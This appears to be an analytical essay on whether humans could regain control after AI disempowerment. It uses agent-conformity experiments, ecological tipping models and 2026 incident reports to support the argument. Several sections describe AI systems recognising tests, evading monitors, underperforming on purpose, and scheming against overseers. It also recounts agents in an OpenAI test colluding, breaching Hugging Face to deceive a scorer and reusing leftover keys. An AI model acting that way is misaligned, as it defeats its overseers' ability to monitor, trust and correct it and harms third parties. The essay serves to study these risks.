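Researchers can test a group of AI agents for hysteresis by pushing it into a new state and back to see whether it returns along the same path. They can restart the group as often as they like, but nobody can run this test on the disempowerment of a whole society. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured hysteresis this way in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. A group that outsiders had pushed into a new opinion kept it after the outsiders left. How long such a state lasts depends on the size of the group. The same reasoning helps with the harder question of whether people could ever recover from an AI takeover.

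### Fifty agents and two opinions

Each group had 50 agents running on the same language model, and each agent supported one of two opposing opinions. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous answer. The prompt did not tell it to agree with the others. The researchers measured these responses for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats or dogs.

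One formula fitted almost all the answers. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is then:

P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards one of the opinions.

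With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if only 10% of the group support the first opinion, an agent picks it just 6% of the time, and the minority shrinks further. The group is then stuck with an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. With a stronger bias of h = 0.3, an agent facing the same 10% minority picks the first opinion 12% of the time, so the minority grows until it takes over. For β = 2, the minority takes over only if h is above about 0.27. If β is below 1, a group can't get stuck.

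For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the side of the line where a group can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model tested and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they were biased against. The line correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they went back to the one they favored.

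The team then added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", and evenly divided groups on Gemma 3 27B settled on the first. Thirty-five stubborn agents supporting the second shifted a group of 50 toward it, and the shift lasted after they were removed. For renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents, more than four for every ordinary one, had only a temporary effect, because the group had no second stable state to stay in.

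In a further test, the researchers gradually replaced 30 stubborn agents on one side with 30 on the other, then reversed the process. The group switched opinion at a different point in each direction, which is direct evidence of hysteresis. According to their equations, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 stubborn agents can tip a group of 50 away from its bias. Removing them does not bring the group back, but adding about 6 on the other side does.

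This could make it harder for a company to notice that its agents have shifted, because each agent would give its usual answer when tested alone. An attacker might not need many agents. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough, and because agents respond to the opinions they see, a few that post constantly could have the effect of many.

The experiment has important limits. The agents gave their opinions only as single labels, and the experiment did not test whether a group would also act against its bias. The agents exchanged no arguments, and the team turned off or minimized reasoning in models that could reason before answering. All five wordings of the prompt produced the S-shaped response, but the wording could move a pair across the line. Memory might change the results in either direction, since an agent that remembered its own view might resist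 the majority or, after a long period of agreement, be harder to win back.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on an opinion against its own bias, even if people would not want the opinion it is biased towards. A group that chooses dogs despite a bias towards cats harms nobody. A group biased towards a harmful opinion might do less damage if it got stuck on the other one.

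Two experiments from 2025, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, suggest that such group effects also occur in other set-ups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that language-model agents could settle on shared conventions through local interactions. Flint, Aiello and their co-authors found that interaction could strengthen, weaken or reverse agents' individual biases. A convention such as which side of the road to drive on corresponds to h = 0, because neither choice is better in itself. Both choices are stable once conformity is strong enough, and whichever gains an early majority tends to last.

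### Why larger groups stay stuck for longer

De Marzo and colleagues' model makes the shifted state metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time but the group eventually returns, although they describe the group as permanently tipped. Each agent keeps a small chance of going against the majority. If enough agents do so by chance at about the same time, the group crosses the boundary and its bias carries it the rest of the way back.

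The same formula describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, show that the expected time before such a system switches grows as e^(CN), where N is the number of atoms (here, agents) and C is the height of the ridge between the two states, as in the escape-time formula for the ice-age jumps. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, C is about 0.158. In the table, each agent answers once per round on average, and the figures leave out a factor that varies much more slowly with group size than e^(CN) does.

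| Agents in the group | Approximate rounds before the group returns to its bias |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 7 million |
| 200 | 50 trillion |

The wait grows so steeply because more agents have to deviate at the same time in a larger group. In this example, support for the first opinion must rise by chance from about 3% to 40% before the group tips back. That takes about 7 extra supporters in a group of 20 and 73 in a group of 200. Real groups might stay stuck even longer than the table suggests, because De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of up to 500 agents and found that the bias tended to weaken as the group grew.

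The calculation assumes that agents deviate independently. If a company replaced the language model behind all its agents at once, a group of 200 could change its opinion as quickly as a group of 20. Making each agent's answers more random is a less reliable remedy. It eventually frees the group in the ordinary model, but Ma and colleagues also study a version in which the agents' influence on each other depends on which opinion is ahead. In that version, more randomness can create a second stable state.

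An operator can restart the group from an even split or add a few stubborn agents on the other side. The group might need trillions of rounds to return by chance, but an operator who notices the problem and still has access could bring it back in minutes.

### Traps with no way out

An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studied such states in simulated robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. In one task, a robot arm had to move an object to a target on a table. If the arm pushed the object over the edge, it could not reach the object again and learned nothing more. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of trials that ended this way rose from 10% to 95%.

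They then ran the same task with a shelf just below the table's edge, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table as often as before, but no trial ended in a permanent loss. Since only the shelf had changed, the comparison shows that the frequency of accidents is separate from whether they are permanent. For AI, the equivalent of the shelf would be anything that lets people regain control after losing it, such as a power supply that no AI system can operate.

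Without such a way back, even small risks accumulate. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that if the chance of entering an absorbing state stays above some fixed level above zero at every step, the system is certain to enter it eventually. The system has a good chance of never entering it only if the risk keeps falling quickly. For example, a risk that is 1% in the first year and halves every year afterwards adds up to about 2% over all time.

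### The chance of regaining control

Suppose people have a 1% chance of losing control of AI each year. If they can never regain it, the chance that they still have it after 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If they can regain it, the system moves back and forth between human control and loss of control. In the long run, the share of time under human control is the yearly chance of regaining control divided by the sum of the yearly chances of regaining and losing it.

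| Yearly chance of regaining control | In control after 100 years | In control after 1,000 years | Long-run share of time in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The first two rows are almost the same after a century but very different after a thousand years. A very small chance of recovery therefore makes little difference to people alive today or their grandchildren, but greatly changes the distant future. Raising the chance of recovery from 1% to 10% a year helps within the first century. In the long run, making losses of control ten times rarer would help just as much, because the share depends only on the ratio between the chance of losing control and the chance of recovering it.

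This two-state chain assumes that neither probability changes over time. The probability of recovery is unlikely to stay constant, given what happened to the heavily fertilised grasslands and what may happen to unused skills. The chance of regaining control might be high in the first year, while people still remember how to do without AI, and much lower after fifty years. If so, the early years after a loss of control matter more than the averages in the table suggest.

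### Which losses would be permanent?

Human extinction is an absorbing state. Cases in which people survive are harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, distinguishes two such cases. In irreversible civilisational collapse, survivors can never rebuild enough of their society for a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and no realistic way to regain it.

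Both parts of the second definition matter. People who delegate most decisions to AI are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace the AI or change its objectives. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route back would stay closed. Showing severe damage or a failure to recover by a particular date is not enough. They recommend that researchers who have measured only non-recovery by some date report that result and not claim permanence.

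The two-state chain shows why this caution is justified. If the chance of regaining control were 0.1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of not regaining it within a century. A century of failure would hardly help people tell a very long loss from a permanent one. Searching for a way out has a similar weakness. Shaik and Venkataraman label a state irrecoverable when a search in their simulator finds no way back, and they call this a conservative count. But a search can miss an exit that exists, and a society is much harder to search than a simulated table.

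Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety measures only by the share of catastrophes that people recover from. Suppose 10 catastrophes are possible, two of them permanent, and a new safeguard prevents one of the permanent ones and six of the others. The safeguard halves the number of permanent catastrophes but raises their share of the total from one in five to one in three.

The case for permanent lock-in begins with the fact that human rulers die and their successors often want something else, whereas an AI system could copy its goals exactly and keep them for as long as it had working computers. It could also correct errors, for example by storing three copies of its goals, comparing them every year and overwriting any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of corruption in a year, two will fail in the same year about once in 330,000 years. With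 five copies, three will fail together about once in 100 million years. As with the groups of agents, each addition multiplies the expected life of the state.

Lock-in would also require that the AI have no rivals. Many past governments fell to foreign enemies or to their own subjects. A single AI system that controlled the world's industry and weapons might face neither threat, and it could also defend its position. If all these conditions held, humans might not regain control by chance before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

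The case for eventual exit rests on objections to each of these conditions. Copies protect only against errors that occur independently. If a single design flaw or physical disaster had a 0.01% chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the average wait for such a failure would be 10,000 years, however many copies there were. A severe solar storm, a pandemic among the people who maintained the machines, or the exhaustion of a vital material might have this effect.

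Exact copying doesn't guarantee constant behaviour either. An AI system that builds more capable successors has to express its goals in a new design, and small changes could accumulate over many generations of machines. Even unchanged goals might lead to different actions in a changed world. A system that runs a planet would also probably consist of many parts with different tasks and information, and some of those parts could become rivals even if they had started with the same goals.

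These objections make it doubtful that any particular AI regime would last forever. They give less reason to expect that people would regain control, since a regime could fall to another AI system. Mathematicians call a set of states closed if a process can move among them but never leave the set. The states in which AI systems hold power could form such a set, so human disempowerment could be permanent even if no single regime lasted more than a few centuries.

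If each AI regime lasts 200 years on average and people have a 5% chance of taking back control whenever one falls, they will wait an average of 4,000 years to regain it. If each fall also carries a 5% chance of human extinction, extinction comes first half the time. A shock large enough to end the regime might well be dangerous to people too, especially if they depended on its machines for food and power. The length of an AI regime therefore matters less than the condition people are in when it falls. They would have a better chance if they still had some independent sources of food and knew how to run a power station.

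### Pacing AI when a loss is final

Whether people can recover from a loss of control also affects how fast they should allow AI to develop. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI, treats loss of control as irreversible. An AI company in the model divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The rate at which control could fail, called the hazard, is:

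hazard = (danger of running the present model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69. The second danger disappears during a pause, but the first continues.

Gan bases the main numbers on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the chance of losing control during those months is 75%. Gan notes that others give much lower figures. One group of forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%.

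An early pause works best in most of the versions of the model that Gan tested. If the company stops capability research for 12 months at the start and moves that computing power to safety, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 15%. The pause adds little risk because the first AI model is fairly safe, and the knowledge gained protects people from all the later ones. A pause in roughly the last month of the 18 does more harm than good, because it prolongs people's exposure to a very dangerous AI model and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer. The best time to pause moves to about the ninth month if stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive and half of any early knowledge goes out of date.

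Slowing down can even increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, one rule Gan tested, which limits the share of computing power used for capability research, raises the chance of losing control by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer at every level of danger.

The model assumes that control, once lost, is never regained. A simple extension lets q be the chance that people recover from any given loss and assumes that development then resumes where it stopped. The 75% chance of losing control corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the 18 months, so the chance of a permanent loss becomes 1 − e^(−1.39(1 − q)). At full speed this is 75% when q is 0, 50% when q is 0.5 and 13% when q is 0.9. A 90% chance of recovery would reduce the risk of permanent loss about as much as the year-long pause does.

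Money and time could therefore go to preparing for recovery instead. Raising q from 50% to 75% halves the hazard of permanent loss. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard through safety research takes at least 2.9 months of a company's entire computing power. Nobody knows what it would cost to halve it with emergency shutdown equipment or trained staff, and the model leaves these out, so it can't be used to recommend them. People could also work on these preparations during a pause in which safety research made no progress, so slowing down might be worthwhile even then.

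Recovery would also change what a regulator can promise. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the combined hazard of three companies below about 5% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. The regulator can't guarantee both unless safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. If half of all losses were recoverable and the limit applied only to permanent ones, that minimum would fall to about 0.47. Gan's condition would then no longer rule out the promise if research were half as productive as assumed, though meeting the condition doesn't show that the regulator could keep it.

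The best date for a pause depends on which losses people can recover from. If q is the same for every AI system, the best date does not change, because the benefits and costs of waiting shrink in proportion. But people are more likely to be able to recover from losing control of a weak system than a strong one. This makes an early pause look even better, because most losses during the extra months with a weak model would be reversible. It would also give a regulator reason to tighten the limit on the monthly hazard as AI became more capable, instead of using the single limit that Gan studies.

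### A loss that lasts for centuries

In the extended model, any recovery counts as a success, even one that takes 500 years, but the people living through those years would not consider it one. If control has failed and the chance of regaining it is 0.1% a year, someone with 80 years left to live has about an 8% chance of seeing it return, compared with zero in an absorbing state. For that person, and probably for their children, the two situations are almost equally bad.

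Whether a loss of control is permanent or only long-lived matters much more to anyone who gives equal weight to people in the distant future. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, a loss lasting 1,000 years takes up a thousandth of that time, whereas a permanent one takes up all the time that remains. Writers on existential risk therefore care a great deal about whether a loss is permanent. For someone concerned mainly with the next few generations, it matters more whether people could recover within decades.

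A long loss of control may also become permanent. Suppose people have a 1% chance each year of losing control and, once they have lost it, a 1% chance each year of regaining it, but also face a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction while they are without it. Extinction is then eventually certain, after an average of 2,100 years, even though people recover from every loss of control but the last. Doubling the chance of regaining control to 2% a year extends the average to 3,100 years.

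## An AI that plans against its overseers: where the comparison with nature fails

When fishing crews took bream out of Lake Veluwe, nothing in the lake was trying to keep the water turbid by falsifying the phosphorus readings or waiting for the crews to leave. In the takeover calculations, people likewise had a fixed yearly chance of regaining control, but an AI system that pursued its own goals could work to lower that chance.

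Such a system would not have to hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that gaining resources or staying in operation could help a system complete its task, even if neither is its final goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist correction.

### Five ways to break the model

The fold equation applies to AI only if people can identify the state and the forcing, the feedbacks are strong enough to create two stable states, the disturbances have no aim, and somebody can reverse the forcing. An AI that plans against its overseers could undermine all four conditions.

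If an AI system could tell when people were measuring it, it could behave well at those times and differently at others. People would record a healthy state while the real state declined, so they could no longer identify x. Warning signs like those at Peter Lake would also become less reliable. If overseers timed how quickly they corrected the system's errors, the system could make only easily corrected errors while they were timing.

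The AI could also choose when to push. Suppose chance events move r between 0 and −0.3, so that the safety margin varies between 1.00 and 0.45. A shove of 0.5 fails at r = 0, but the AI could wait until r was low enough for the same shove to succeed, and likely to stay low. It could choose where to push as well. Human control rests on many things, including passwords, power switches, courts and trained staff, and the AI, unlike a storm, could target only the weak ones. Both choices break the condition that disturbances have no aim.

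The strength of the feedbacks would change too. People might establish that each loss of skill causes only a small further loss, which would rule out a second stable state. An AI system could then encourage organisations to adopt procedures that only AI can carry out, until the losses reinforced each other strongly enough to make one possible. Stronger feedback would also move the return threshold further away.

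Finally, the AI could stop people from reversing the forcing, for instance by running on computers they could not reach. After a tip at r = 0, people normally have to raise r to just above 0.385 to reverse it. If the AI lowers r by 0.2, they have to supply an increase of more than 0.585, and if it can offset every increase, r never reaches the threshold.

### The same push, random or directed

The fold equation at r = 0 shows how much direction matters. If the system starts at x = 1 and something pushes it down with a constant strength p, then dx/dt = x − x³ − p. This has the same effect as lowering r to −p, so the system never tips if p is below 0.385.

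With p = 0.40 and no randomness, x slows almost to a halt near 0.577. It still passes the old boundary at 0 after about 17 time units and reaches −1 after about 19.

Now suppose the push has the same strength, but a coin toss decides in each time unit whether it goes up or down. The system then needs about 18 downward pushes in a row to cross 0, which takes roughly half a million time units on average.

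An opponent can also tip the system while keeping its steady push below the limit of 0.385. A steady push of 0.38 leaves x at 0.63 and raises the boundary to 0.52, so a shove of 0.11 is enough to tip the system, compared with 1.00 before the push. The opponent may not need to supply the shove, because a steady push, like any fall in r, makes the system far more likely to tip by chance. Investigators who looked only at the final shock would conclude that the loss of control was an accident.

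Plans for steering a system away from a fold can fail for a similar reason. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk assume that the controller knows the whole course of the disturbance in advance. Their lowest-effort control leaves the system on the border between recovery and tipping. This is efficient if the forecast is right, but an opponent who knew the plan could tip the system with only a tiny extra push.

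### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst case

Researchers often measure a system's safety by its "basin stability", which *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes as the probability that the system stays in its basin of attraction, given some distribution of disturbances. Averaging over a distribution is sensible for storms, but not for an opponent, because an opponent chooses its actions rather than drawing them from a distribution.

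*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) uses a worst-case measure, the smallest push in any direction that can move the system out of its basin. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a system tips only if a shock moves it more than 0.5 in one particular direction. The table gives the share of randomly directed shocks of size 1 that tip it.

| Number of variables | Random shocks that tip the system |
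|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 20 | about 1 in 100 |
| 100 | about 1 in 20 million |

In every row, an opponent who knows the weak direction needs a shock only half as large and succeeds every time. With 100 variables, a million random trials would most likely produce no failures.

*Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* (Halekotte and Feudel, 2020) searched for the smallest fatal shocks in models of 59 plant–pollinator networks and the British power grid. In the grid model, the weakest point was a single line connecting the seven northernmost nodes to the other 113. Five of the seven consumed power and only two generated it, so the line was already carrying a heavy load. The study placed the generators at random, so this result does not identify a weak point in the real British grid. The smallest shock found by such a search is only an upper limit, because the search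 can't rule out a smaller one.

Worst-case measures also depend on which shocks the analyst considers possible. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) ignores any shock with zero probability and sets the critical size to infinity if no remaining shock can tip the system. If an analyst wrongly assigned zero probability to the one shock an opponent would choose, the system would look perfectly safe.

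These measures cover a single shock, whereas an opponent may keep pushing while people keep responding. Viability theory deals with that case. Given a set of acceptable states and the actions people can take, it identifies the viability kernel, which contains every state from which they can keep the system acceptable forever. Reachability analysis identifies the states a system can get to. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the "capture basin" of a target as all the states from which the system can reach it in finite time. For AI, the target might be a situation in which nobody can switch a system off, and a worst-case analysis would look for the starting states from which the system could get there whatever people did.

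In *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021) apply viability theory to a lake whose farmers can change their phosphorus input only gradually. In some states outside the kernel, the water is still clear, but even the fastest permitted cut comes too late to keep it clear. They also compute a "guaranteed" kernel, the states that people can keep acceptable whatever values the uncertain parameters take. They designed it for committees whose members disagree about how a lake works, but it also covers an opponent who picks the worst value every time. For Lake Bourget in France, the guaranteed kernel contained some states under a strict phosphorus limit. When the team let one more parameter vary, within a range of about 4%, the guaranteed kernel was empty.

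The fold equation behaves similarly. Suppose r = 0, people can push x up by at most 0.2, and an opponent can push it down by at most 0.5. In the worst case the net push is 0.30 downwards, and people can guarantee that they stay in control if x starts above 0.34. If the opponent's limit rises to 0.6, the worst-case net push is 0.40 downwards and people can't guarantee control from any starting point. Just before the guarantee disappears, it still holds for every starting x above 0.58.

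### What current models do in tests

The best-documented ingredient of such opposition is the ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same companies' older ones. The study did not measure how often models consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested.

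Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. It cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

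A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar link. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, and one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

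A model that gets better at telling tests from ordinary use could look safer in tests while behaving worse in ordinary use. Suppose it misbehaves 5% of the time when it classifies its situation as ordinary use, and 0.1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it classifies 80% of cases correctly, it misbehaves in 1.1% of tests and 4.0% of ordinary use. If it classifies 99% correctly, the rate in tests falls to 0.15%, about a seventh of what it was, while the rate in ordinary use rises slightly to 4.95%.

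Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, according to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. Sonnet 5 also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. We can't tell from these two findings alone how much of the improvement is real. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness they measure.

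Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor that reasoning. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on trials in which researchers told the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

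None of this shows that a model has settled, long-term goals of its own. When researchers tell a model to evade a monitor, they learn what it can do but little about what it would do without the instruction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, with internal signs that it recognised them as transgressive, but it took them to serve a user's goals. To establish that a model has a settled goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks and over long periods, even when doing so made its assigned work worse.

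This distinction matters less for a local loss of control, where an aim that lasts a few days can be enough, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. A general takeover would probably require many copies of an AI system to pursue compatible aims for much longer.

### An inconsistent opponent

Present systems may be too inconsistent to work steadily against their overseers. Their answers can change with the wording of a question, and copies with different tasks may interfere with each other. In the fold equation, an opponent that pushes with a strength of 0.40 but lapses in one time unit out of ten still tips the system in about 50 units on average. If it lapses half the time, it needs more than 100,000. Inconsistency therefore protects well only while it is severe, and developers have commercial reasons to reduce it. Systems that start out divided can also converge. De Marzo and colleagues,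 for example, studied groups of agents that settled on one opinion.

Much of the risk, including gradual disempowerment, needs no opponent at all, and comparisons with lakes and grasslands remain useful there.

### Bacteria and tumours

Bacteria adapt to antibiotics without planning. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. If resistance slows their growth, it should become rarer once doctors use less of the drug. This happened in Finland after doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related antibiotics in the early 1990s. Helena Seppälä and her co-authors found that the share of resistant group A streptococci, which cause throat infections, fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

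Britain had a different experience with sulphonamides, an older class of antibiotics. Prescriptions fell by about 98% between 1991 and 1999, but Virve Enne and her co-authors found that the share of resistant *E. coli* at a London hospital rose from 40% to 46%. Resistance can persist because further mutations remove the disadvantage of carrying it, and the genes responsible may sit beside others that protect against drugs still in use. The idea that removing a cause may not undo its effects therefore still holds when the opponent adapts.

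Combining treatments also works against adaptation. If one bacterium in 10 million resists one drug and one in 10 million resists another, only one in 100 trillion should resist both, provided the two kinds of resistance are independent. Safeguards for AI need the same independence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic safety document, objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions, though it adds that this does not show the model to be unsafe.

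Adaptive cancer therapy aims to control a tumour that doctors cannot eliminate. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to a drug, which frees the resistant cells from competition. Robert Gatenby and his co-workers in Florida treated men with advanced prostate cancer until a blood marker fell by half, then paused until it returned to its starting level. In results published in 2022, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 men on this schedule, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment. The study was small and was not randomised.

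Doctors use a marker of the tumour's response to decide when to pause treatment, so the method depends on that marker being reliable. Tumour cells do not lower the marker to obtain a pause, but an AI system might behave well to get its restrictions lifted. If it could read about safeguards that people had not yet used, it could also prepare for them, whereas bacteria have to encounter a drug, or something like it, before selection can favour resistance.

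AI systems can also adapt without planning. If developers keep retraining a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may select for misconduct that the monitor cannot detect. Keeping some tests out of training would slow this down, much as reserving certain antibiotics for infections that nothing else can treat slows the spread of resistance.

### What people can still use

If an AI can recognise tests, the absence of alarms from a monitor is weak evidence of safety, but an alarm is still worth investigating. A long record without accidents also loses much of its value as evidence, because the AI may have been waiting to act. Estimates of thresholds and waiting times are unreliable too if the AI can change the feedbacks that determine them.

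Measures that work regardless of an AI system's intentions are more reliable. Staff who can do the work themselves, and power supplies that no AI system can operate, would help people recover from an accident or an attack. These measures need protection, however, because an opponent would have a reason to weaken them first. Lakes and grasslands also still suggest something useful about legacies, since people would have to rebuild lost skills and institutions even after defeating an opponent.

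Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that OpenAI regards the model's underlying alignment as the main way to avoid harm, and monitoring as an additional layer. This approach works best if training prevents an opponent from arising. Worst-case analysis assumes that training has failed, and it requires an upper limit on what the opponent could do, because no state is safe against unlimited pushes.

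Developers estimate that limit partly by testing what their models can do, but a model could deliberately underperform on the tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted by Transformer, says the company "would likely be unable to catch" covert underperformance. It is safer to set the limit by controlling which networks, accounts and machines a system can reach, but this works only if the barriers hold. The barrier around the system that attacked Hugging Face failed.

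## The AI agent incidents of 2026: two measures of how secure human control is

People regained control after that barrier failed in July, and after the other AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. Those recoveries are evidence of how fast people can respond to failures of that size, but much weaker evidence of how large a failure people could recover from.

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling separated these two properties in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), where he argued that a system's speed of return to equilibrium is different from its ability to persist through disturbances. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he called the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of the disturbance a system can absorb "ecological resilience".

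### Spraying the spruce budworm

Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. It is rare for decades, then multiplies and kills most of the mature fir over large areas. Young trees survive, and the forest grows back. Holling considered such a forest unstable but highly resilient.

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, modelled the outbreaks. In simplified form, with an illustrative food limit of 20, the equation for the budworm population x is:

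dx/dt = Rx(1 − x/20) − x²/(1 + x²)

The first term is growth, and the second is the number of budworms that birds eat, which levels off once the birds are full. R rises as the trees grow, because birds then have more foliage to search.

As R rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the resting population rises from 0.33 to 0.76, and the factor by which it must grow to cause an outbreak falls from twelve to two. The rate at which it recovers from a small disturbance falls by only 38%, so someone who timed recoveries would badly underestimate how much closer an outbreak had come. When R exceeds about 0.53, the low resting population is no longer possible.

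In a natural outbreak, the budworms kill the mature trees, which brings R back down. Canadian forest managers sprayed insecticide, which protected the timber and the jobs that depended on it but also kept the mature foliage alive and R high. Holling concluded that suppressing outbreaks had made the forest vulnerable to a larger and more intense one.

### The July attack, timed from several starting points

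In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and some of the tasks were impossible. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

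OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, which erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online and messaging each other again.

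According to OpenAI, the agents that restored the message board ran on a model that the company had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The rebuilt service may have failed so quickly partly because erasing the messages did not erase what the model had learned.

The time people took to regain control depends on where the clock starts and stops.

| From | To | Days |
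|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents first use the service to reach the internet | 20 July: OpenAI begins containment | 55 |
| 27 June: alert about the test | 20 July: OpenAI begins containment | 23 |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts their access | 2 |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 19 July: alert that starts OpenAI's investigation | 8 |
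| 20 July: OpenAI begins containment | 29 July: OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the model family | 9 |

The date Hugging Face cut access comes from the company's own timeline, as summarised by the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

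OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it does not know why they ended, so part of the recovery may have been luck. OpenAI's own systems also remained exposed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

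### Pauses, restarts and a second escape

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a wider pause in some of the company's training. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, was still on hold in late August.

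Other incidents came to light more slowly, weeks or months after they happened, even though the known damage was small. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

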